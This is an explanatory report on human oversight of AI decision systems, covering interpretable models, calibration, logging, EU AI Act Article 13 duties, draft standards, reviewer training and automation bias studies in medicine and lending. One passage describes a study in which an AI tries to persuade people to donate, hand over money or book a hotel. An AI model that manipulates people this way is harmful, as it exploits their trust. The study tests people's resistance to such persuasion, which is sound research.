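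### Interpretable models and complex ones

Some models, such as a short list of rules or a points score, are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using these inherently interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her main argument is that a second, simpler model used to explain a complex one cannot match it completely, because then nobody would need the complex one. If the simpler model agrees with the complex one in 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell which those are.

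Rudin also denies that making a model interpretable usually makes it less accurate, at least for data with meaningful fields, such as age or number of convictions. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 items of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The list predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. An official can check those inputs in a minute, but a typing error among 130 items may go unnoticed.

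A readable model also lets experts find and remove dangerous patterns. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Rich Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes models that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Doctors could see the asthma term in a readable model and remove it, whereas a neural network might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

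There are good arguments for using models whose workings people cannot read. The philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had evidence that it did. He argues that careful testing matters more than a readable mechanism. Complex models are also often much better at handling images and free text. Punzi and colleagues note that recruitment tools based on keyword overlap are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning, so they may reject a bookkeeper because the advertisement said "accountant". Rudin's group has responded with image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but a large language model has no equivalent short enough to read.

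The result that most challenges Rudin's side concerns the people who review a model's output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked some 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following it when it was right and were worse at correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. The participants were lay people, and trained officials might do better.

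The gains from a readable model therefore go mostly to developers, auditors and the official who approves the system, because they have time to read it before anyone relies on it. Whether those gains justify a loss of accuracy depends partly on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a complex model makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases and reviewers catch 40 percent of them, which leaves 240. A simpler model that makes 500 errors leaves fewer only if reviewers catch more than 52 percent. A provider can't make this comparison without building both models. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be, which is a reasonable requirement for decisions based on tables of records.

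### Calibrated confidence and the option to abstain

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the outputs to which it gives 90 percent confidence, 90 percent should be right, and likewise at every other level:

P(output is right | stated confidence = p) = p

Developers check whether a model's stated confidence is accurate by grouping test cases by that confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that large networks tended to be overconfident, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling removed most of the error. To apply it, the developer divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using cases kept out of training, before converting them to probabilities. This changes the network's confidence in the possible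 answers without changing their ranking.

Calibration alone does not help a reviewer find errors. A system that is right in 92 percent of cases and attaches "92 percent" to every output is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer cannot use that figure to choose which cases to check. Confidence also has to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. If it is, the provider can let the system abstain, leaving cases below a set confidence to a person.

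Take a system that handles 1,000 cases and gets 80 wrong. The 200 cases with the lowest confidence contain 50 of the errors.

| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain, sent to reviewers | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| The rest, decided automatically | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

A random sample of 200 would contain about 16 errors, so the reviewers now see about three times as many errors for the same amount of work. But they never see the other 30. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 62.5 percent of the total, and reviewers who catch four in five of the errors they see would catch half. The benefits agency in the earlier example needed to catch 90 percent, or 72 of these 80 errors. If the 30 unseen errors were spread evenly through the other 800 cases, its reviewers would have to check nearly 600 more cases to find the 22 they still need.

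Calibration gives the manager, but not the reviewer, a useful estimate of how many errors are getting through. If the system is calibrated, its average confidence on the 800 cases will be about 96 percent, so the manager can estimate in advance that about 30 will be wrong and decide whether that is tolerable.

The estimate can become unreliable when the cases change. A model calibrated where 8.5 percent of head scans show bleeding will tend to understate the chance of a bleed in a stroke unit where 30 percent do, so each deployer should repeat the check on its own cases. Later training can also disturb calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant and much less so afterwards. Average accuracy can also hide poor performance for one group. Erik Jones and colleagues showed in *Selective Classification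 Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that letting a system abstain when it is unsure can raise overall accuracy while widening the gap between groups, because the system may be confidently wrong about one of them.

Developers can still provide confidence figures, though how reviewers react to them depends a good deal on how the organisation arranges the review. The review should also include some cases drawn at random from the 800, since otherwise nobody will learn what high-confidence errors look like.

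### Evidence a reviewer can check

Explanations did little for the clinicians who received wrong advice about antidepressants and chest X-rays. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it, which may explain why some explanations do better. Across five experiments, 731 participants looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the answer anyway. In hard mazes, explanations reduced overreliance if they made the answer quicker to check, but not if they took a lot of work to follow. Paying people more for right answers also made them check more.

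This fits the clinical results. A list of items from a patient's history did not let a psychiatrist quickly check whether the drug was suitable, and a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not whether the lung is diseased. But a maze has a single right answer that anyone can trace with a finger, and few decisions about people have an answer like that.

Providers can still make many outputs easier to check. The pay assistant can show the clause of the Union Dues Directive that an answer depends on. Recruitment software can put each extracted fact beside the line of the CV it came from, and a clinical system can show the laboratory value it used and its date. Mathematicians and programmers can go further by using machine-checked proofs.

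A genuine source can still fail to support the statement it is cited for. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang examined four AI search engines and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentences, and only about half of the sentences were fully supported. Today's products are much stronger, but a provider should measure the same two rates for its own. It should also link to the original passage in context, because the next paragraph often contains an exception.

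This kind of evidence helps more with errors of commission than with errors of omission. For example, a radiologist can reject a false outline, but has no outline to check when the software misses a bleed.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A model can give a high confidence score to an input unlike anything in its training data, so developers can't rely on low confidence to flag unfamiliar cases. The TechDispatch adds that even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on unless its developers have given it an explicit way to hand the case over. For example, a system for welfare claims should alert an official when a claimant's income records conflict with their declared income, or when a claimant describes hardship but has no documents to support it.

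The simplest checks need no machine learning. Software can reject inputs the model was not tested on, such as a scan from a different type of scanner or a patient's age outside the tested range. It can also flag readings that make no physical sense. In a guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a hypothetical insulin system that proposes the wrong dose because a faulty device has given it a wrong blood reading. The model may be working as designed. A confidence score would not necessarily reveal the fault, but comparing the reading with the previous one might.

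Statistical detectors go further and measure how much an input differs from the training data, but they raise false alarms. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. Only 90 of its 585 alerts will be genuine. Reviewers who find nothing wrong about five times out of six will soon stop looking. Each alert should therefore include a description of what is unusual ("this scan has thicker slices than any in the test data"), so that a reviewer can dismiss it or act on it in seconds.

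### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

If a claimant appeals a year later, or a patient dies, somebody has to find out what happened. By then the provider may have replaced the model, and a language model may give a different answer to the same question anyway. So the log has to hold the output itself, together with:

- the input as the system received it, including any documents it retrieved
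- the version of the model, its instructions and its thresholds
- the stated confidence and any alerts
- what the reviewer's screen showed
- the reviewer's decision, the time, and the reason for any override

Developers often omit the fourth item. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether a radiologist ignored a warning or never saw one.

*prEN 18229-1*, the draft European standard on logging from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three official standards bodies, requires less than this in one respect. Under its definition of traceability for the AI Act, a system is traceable if an authority or the provider can use the logs to reconstruct enough of how it was functioning to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without explaining why a particular applicant was refused. The contents list has a heading on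 the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

Elsewhere the draft is stricter than many developers would be. It counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so the log of a head-scan system could record that a scan never reached the server. Where harm is irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. The Act's minimum is six months, which may be too short to identify a missed cancer.

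Detailed logs hold sensitive data about patients and applicants and record how fast each employee works. Reviewers who expect managers to use the logs against them may avoid overriding the AI or stop giving honest reasons when they do. A provider can reduce these risks by restricting access and keeping error investigations separate from staff appraisal data, but the deployer has to maintain that separation.

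### What Article 13 requires providers to write down

Good design helps only people who know how to use it, and the AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for telling them. The European Commission's *Article 13* page carries the consolidated text of July 2026. The system's operation must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must cover:

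- the intended purpose, and the provider's contact details
- the level of accuracy, the metrics behind it and the circumstances that may change it
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people, and what input data the system needs
- where applicable, information that helps deployers to explain and interpret outputs
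- the human oversight measures, planned changes, maintenance, and how to collect and read the logs

This is a good list, and a deployer can use it as a checklist when buying any system, high-risk or not. But it is hard for instructions to be both "complete" and "concise", and a provider that fears being sued will favour completeness. The instructions are also for deployers, which are organisations, and Article 13 does not require the provider to check whether the radiologist or loan officer who will rely on the instructions can understand them.

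Many providers also depend on a supplier. Punzi and colleagues examined recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. The law makes the recruitment provider responsible for compliance, but the model's developer holds much of the technical information. They conclude that the resulting gaps can make it hard for employers to oversee the system. They studied only one hypothetical system and one bank, so their analysis does not show how common the problem is, though it is probably familiar to providers that build on closed models.

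### Model cards and system cards

Developers had begun to publish standard documents before the Act existed. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses, data, test results by group and condition, and caveats. A system card describes the product people use, which may combine several models with filters, search tools and instructions. The same model can behave differently in two products. If a bank adds a document search to a language model, for example, the model card doesn't cover how often the search fetches an outdated policy.

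The leading AI companies now use "system card" for the reports they publish with new models, some of which run to more than a hundred pages. These reports focus on dangerous capabilities and safety tests, so they are more useful to regulators and researchers than to a loan officer. Neither kind of card covers the deployer's own decisions, such as its choice of threshold, so the deployer has to add a page describing them.

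### A standard still in draft

Providers who want to know what will satisfy the Act are waiting for harmonised standards. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. According to AESIA, in December 2025 prEN 18229-1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three drafts, with logging in part 1, transparency in part 2 and human oversight in part 3. For help with Article 13, a provider therefore mainly needs part 2, although part 1 has a short clause on instructions for use.

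Part 1 went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. The German standards body, DIN (2026), took comments on part 3 until 7 October. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only the quality management standard had come out. To save time, the bodies have decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that does well at the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on such a draft will go into the next version. The first edition may therefore appear with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Developers can use the draft now as a list of things to log, but it may change and gives them no legal protection yet.

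### How complete the documents are, and whether anyone reads them

Many public documents omit what a responsible person would look for first. *Evaluating Transparency in AI/ML Model Characteristics for FDA-Reviewed Medical Devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 American devices on 17 characteristics, such as the training data and measured accuracy. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Hospitals may receive fuller manuals than the public does, and American rules on documenting health software differ from European ones. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, gave developers of large models an average score of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The criteria changed between the two years, so the averages are only roughly comparable.

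There is much less research on whether reviewers read or understand these documents. One small study suggests what reviewers would want from them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved points by working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and they asked for more insight into its capabilities. A good document could have given them some of that insight at the start. But the workshops gathered opinions and designs, so they don't establish that reviewers with such a document would catch more errors.

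A long manual, like a long explanation, could make the people who approve a system more confident without making them better judges of it. A provider can test this with little effort by giving ten future users the instructions and a few wrong outputs, and counting how many they catch.

### A limitation a reviewer can act on

Instructions for the head-scan software might contain this sentence:

> Performance may be reduced on images of suboptimal quality.

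It is true, and it may satisfy a lawyer, but a radiologist can do nothing with it. It leaves open what counts as poor quality, whether the software will miss bleeds or invent them, and what to do about it. The British audit contains enough to write something better:

> If the patient moved during the scan, the software may outline an area where there is no bleed. In an audit of 1,315 scans, movement caused 21 of 69 false flags. Look for the same bright area on the neighbouring slices before you report a bleed. If the blur makes this impossible, consider repeating the scan. The software also missed 16 of 112 bleeds, mostly small ones in the space around the brain, so check that space on every scan, including those without a flag.

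Each entry names a condition the radiologist can see, the direction of the error, how often it happened and what to do next. The second also covers an error of omission.

A radiologist looking at a flag on a blurred scan needs to know what share of such flags are false, and the figure of 21 in 69 still doesn't give that. To calculate it, the provider would also have to count the correct flags on blurred scans. Providers that log image quality with each output could publish this share.

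## Choosing, training and informing the people responsible

To follow the advice to compare neighbouring slices of a blurred scan, a radiologist must already be able to read a head scan and know what the software's outline means. The deployer has to find people with that knowledge or provide the training. It also has to keep telling radiologists how their decisions turned out, because they can only learn which flags to distrust by finding out which ones were wrong.

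### What each role has to know

Responsible people need to know the subject, the system and the ways the system is known to fail, in amounts that depend on their role. For the head-scan software, a hospital might set these requirements:

| Role | Subject | System | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Can read head scans alone to the usual standard | What a flag and an outline mean, and what the software does not look for | What movement, tumours and calcified structures look like when they cause a false flag; where missed bleeds tend to be |
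| Safety officer | Enough radiology to sort errors by cause | Which version and threshold are running, and how to read the logs | How often each failure happens, and whether it is becoming more common |
| Approving manager | What a missed bleed or a false alarm does to a patient | Which patients and scanners the provider tested it on | Which failures would be intolerable in this hospital, and for which patients |

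Each entry should describe something a colleague can check, such as whether a radiologist looks at the neighbouring slices.

Subject knowledge matters most for reviewers, because without it they have no grounds for disagreeing with the system. The TechDispatch on human oversight points out that only someone with expertise in radiology or finance may be able to oversee software that reads MRI scans or scores mortgage applicants. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone show how much this knowledge can matter, using an experiment in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at classifying pictures of birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People looking for fake reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which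 was less accurate than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is a hypothesis, but it gives organisations a reason to test how well candidates do the task unaided before making them reviewers. As systems improve, fewer candidates will outperform them, and reviewers will depend more on source documents and on knowing where the system fails.

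General knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for understanding the particular system. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning scored lower but felt more confident. Experience in the job doesn't reliably protect people from wrong suggestions either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists from 81.3 to 24.8 percent, only five points above that of inexperienced ones.

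### What a course should cover

According to the TechDispatch, training for the people who oversee a system should include at least:

- how the system works in general, and what it can and can't do
- a sample of cases it got wrong, with instructions for responding to the most common failures
- what the reviewer has to do, such as approving or rejecting an output, giving reasons, or recording their own judgement first
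- the tools for correcting the system or taking back control
- the aim of the review, including which kind of error to watch for most
- criteria for a good decision where no answer is objectively right

The course should also suit people with different levels of expertise. A new loan officer may need to learn what a normal application looks like before seeing unusual ones.

The sample of failures deserves most of the training time, since the general courses that employers run to meet the AI literacy duty will lack it. A bank could collect twenty past applications that its model scored very inaccurately and give officers the documents available at the time. If the bank has logged enough errors, an analyst can fit a short decision tree to them, which may show that the model does worst on, say, self-employed applicants with less than two years of accounts. A bank with a new system has no such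 log and will have to ask the provider for failed test cases.

Staff may know the aim of the review and still act on a different one. The TechDispatch describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A course that tells recruiters to look for discrimination will achieve little if they believe their employer cares only about filling posts.

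### Meeting failures in training

The TechDispatch states that direct exposure to failures in training can reduce automation bias, but the experiment it cites supports a narrower claim. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check for themselves by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes.

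The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that made no mistakes.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed faults in training. The second group had also checked more while everything seemed normal, clicking about 19 times a minute instead of 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 percent failing to notice it. The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure on the job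 what the others had learned in training, but in a hospital such a failure could kill a patient.

The training did not make students less likely to follow wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, split almost equally between the two groups. A fifth of these students had looked at all the information that contradicted the diagnosis but still followed the aid. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and a colleague found the opposite pattern. People who encountered false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm.

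Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function. A hospital could easily get this wrong, because radiologists notice and report false flags, but missed bleeds are found only if somebody looks for them. A course built from staff reports would consist mostly of false flags and leave radiologists unprepared for missed bleeds, which are more dangerous.

The experiment had about a dozen students in each group, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the benefit is. The test also took place on the same day as the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last a month. Some later work supports the idea that failures make a strong impression. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used a similar aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before, and found that failures had stronger effects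 than length of use.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Both findings can be true if "prevented" means eliminated, since 18 percent of the better-trained students still missed the fault. An organisation can expect practice on failures to reduce errors, but should not count on it where people must catch almost every fault.

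Telling people about a specific weakness takes less time than letting them experience it. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on such instructions. They used a control task that changed as people worked, and the second experiment was more demanding. The instructions improved the joint performance of people and AI. The warning in the 2008 experiment was general, which may be why it helped so little at the first missed fault. However, a specific warning can cover only weaknesses that somebody has already found.

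### Trials with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

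Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points.

Twenty hours of training clearly did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. The gap between the groups also doesn't measure how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than they would have done unaided, because the comparison group had correct advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a talk about this research, wrongly describes the gap as a drop relative to unassisted physicians.

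The same notice credits "a structured AI literacy intervention" with a gain of 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The trial's registration by Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specifies at least ten hours of training for all participants. The 60 physicians differed in whether they could use ChatGPT-4o, so the gain came from access to the model. To find out what a course achieves, an organisation has to give the same mix of right and wrong outputs to people who have taken it and people who have not. An employer that trains its staff in batches can do this cheaply by comparing the first batch with those still waiting.

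A lecture alone seems to do little. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked through cases with a chatbot. They still did not reliably tell helpful AI influence from harmful. The paper recommends practice on cases followed by a discussion of what went wrong.

Interactive teaching may do more, though the best evidence concerns a different problem, resisting persuasion by an AI. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had 274 American adults either watch a video on the history of AI or play a language model being trained. An AI then tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel. The role-play cut the odds of persuasion by 42 percent. But persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including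 the appeal for Save the Children, so the participants may have become warier without becoming better at telling good advice from bad.

Information about the specific case can add to what a course provides. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two kinds of information separately, but the traffic light probably accounted for most of the improvement, because only the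 light differed from case to case. It will not flag an error when the rating models make the same mistake as the main model.

### What the meta-analysis measured

People can also learn about a system by using it, if they find out when it was wrong. Most experiments on people and AI have not given participants that feedback, which affects how to read the best-known result in the field. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

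Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely scores are spread:

g ≈ (average score of people with AI − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people alone score 72 on a test, the AI alone scores 80, and people with the AI score 78, with a standard deviation of 10. Leaving out a small correction for small samples, g is (78 − 80) ÷ 10 = −0.2 when people with the AI are compared with the AI alone, and (78 − 72) ÷ 10 = +0.6 when they are compared with people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, with g = +0.64 for people with AI compared with people alone. AI usually helped people, but often not enough to match the AI by itself.

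Combining people with AI improved performance where people were better than the AI to begin with (g = +0.46) and reduced it where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Neither explanations nor confidence figures had a significant effect on average.

An average score doesn't capture everything a hospital needs to know about safety. A combination with a negative g might still make fewer fatal errors, if reviewers catch those but lose points by making trivial changes. The experiments also used the AI systems available at the time, and in more than 95 percent of the combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The result therefore applies to that arrangement and doesn't show how well others might work.

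### Does outcome feedback help?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and recorded whether participants had any opportunity to learn. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning that participants never heard what the right answer was. Only ten of the 74 gave feedback in any of their conditions. Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without it:

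| Experimental conditions | Number of results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The last two rows suggest why explanations have been disappointing. A clinician who sees a heatmap highlight the bones but is never told the diagnosis has no reason to connect the highlighted bones with a wrong prediction. If the clinician learns each time that the prediction was wrong, highlighted bones become a warning sign. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference, perhaps because participants had fewer clues to connect with the errors.

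The evidence for this is still thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so people in those conditions may have gained nothing over the better of the two alone. The difference between the last two rows is estimated at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. No study assigned only some of its participants to get feedback, so the experiments that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, feedback may be easiest to provide on tasks with clear answers, where people would do better anyway. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effect held in all twelve versions. That makes feedback a more plausible explanation but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

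People's scores might also improve because they learn to defer to the AI. In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants who had informative signals to learn from came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. This raises the average score, but a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors needs to learn when to disagree.

Organisations still have good reason to give reviewers feedback, because it takes little work where the outcomes are already on file and reviewers have few other ways to discover their mistakes. The safety officer should tell reviewers about their correct acceptances and false overrides as well as the errors they missed. A radiologist who hears only about missed bleeds will become more suspicious of everything. But in a random sample of unflagged scans, the software will have been right about 71 times out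 of 72, so feedback based on that sample could encourage the carelessness it is meant to prevent. It therefore makes sense to include more errors than a random sample would, and to tell reviewers how rare errors really are.

### When feedback misleads

People can keep a wrong belief despite immediate feedback if their own decisions affect what they see. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because in both groups 70 percent recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. After each decision, the physician learned at once whether the patient had recovered. The 105 physicians in the analysis had an average of 13 years' experience, yet they generally trusted the labels and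 struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

For example, suppose a physician believes the labels and treats 20 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but only 10 of the 30 others. On average, 16 patients in the first group will recover (14 treated and 2 untreated), compared with 11 in the second (7 treated and 4 untreated), so the labels look right. Only a comparison of treated patients, 14 out of 20 against 7 out of 10, shows that the drug works equally well in both groups. People rarely make that comparison in their heads as they work through cases, so the organisation should show them the rates side by side.

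### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. By then the officer has forgotten the application, and the bank may have changed its model. If the bank's logs preserve what the officer would have seen, the officer can practise on old cases, deciding 40 applications from three years ago in an afternoon and learning the outcome after each one. For current cases, early signs such as a missed payment in the first three months can provide earlier feedback, though some borrowers miss a payment and then repay in full.

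A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a decision was good. If an officer approves 100 loans that each have a 5 percent chance of default, about five borrowers will default even though every approval was reasonable. An officer who treats each default as a mistake will become too strict. Feedback should therefore cover groups of similar loans and compare the number of defaults with the numbers that the model and the officer predicted.

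The bank finds out when it was wrong to approve a loan, but not when it was wrong to refuse one, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. An officer who wrongly overrides the model to refuse someone will therefore never find out. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. The library of old cases has the same gap, since it contains outcomes only for people who got a loan.

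The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. If a bank lends to 60 randomly chosen applicants from just below its threshold and 51 repay, it can estimate that about 85 percent of such applicants would repay, give or take roughly ten points. The nine who default are left with a debt they can't pay, so the loans should be small and the applicants close to the threshold. Random approval is unacceptable where a wrong approval could injure someone else, as with releasing a dangerous prisoner.

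Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers instead. If a bank assigns applications to officers at random and some officers are more lenient than others, it can learn from the lenient officers' borrowers how applicants whom stricter officers refuse tend to fare. This requires no deliberate risk, but it provides no information about applicants whom every officer refuses. A second officer can review those applicants' original documents without seeing the first decision. This review can catch a misread payslip, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would have repaid, and both officers may share a prejudice.

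Hospitals have a similar gap. If the software and the radiologist both miss a small bleed, the hospital may learn of it only if the patient comes back there. A specialist who reread a random sample of the scans that both had passed as clear would find some of the other missed bleeds.

### Retraining after an update

After an update, what reviewers have learned about a system may no longer be true. For example, a system might be right in 920 of 1,000 test cases, and an update might raise that to 950 by correcting 60 old errors and introducing 30 new ones. The system now makes fewer errors overall, but 30 of its 50 errors are in cases where reviewers have learned to trust it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, showed that for this reason an update that makes a model more accurate can make the people working with it perform worse. The paper measures an update's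 compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is 890 out of 920, or about 97 percent.

The deployer should ask the provider to run both versions on the same cases and share those that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Reviewers can then practise on those 30 cases before the switch. They also need to know which old errors no longer occur, or they will keep overriding outputs that are now correct. The safety officer should remove outdated examples from the course and restart the error count, because the old version's error rate no longer applies.

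Annual refresher courses are too infrequent, because a provider may update a system several times a year. Deployers should retrain staff after any change that affects where the system makes errors, including a new threshold, a change to a language model's instructions, or a new scanner. Minor updates may need only a one-page note with two or three examples. Deployers can't prepare staff if the provider changes a hosted model without warning, so the contract should require notice and enough time to train staff before the old version is withdrawn.

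## Arranging the review: order, second readers, time and authority

A loan officer who has practised on the bank's worst errors can still miss one if the screen shows the model's score first, forty applications are waiting and the branch manager dislikes overrides. The deployer controls these conditions by deciding whether reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own, whether a second person checks, how many minutes each case gets, and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the system.

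### How far wrong advice pulls a reviewer

The order of events matters because people find it hard to ignore an answer they have already seen. The mammography experiment described earlier (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) shows how this effect varies with experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
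|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. On the researchers' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

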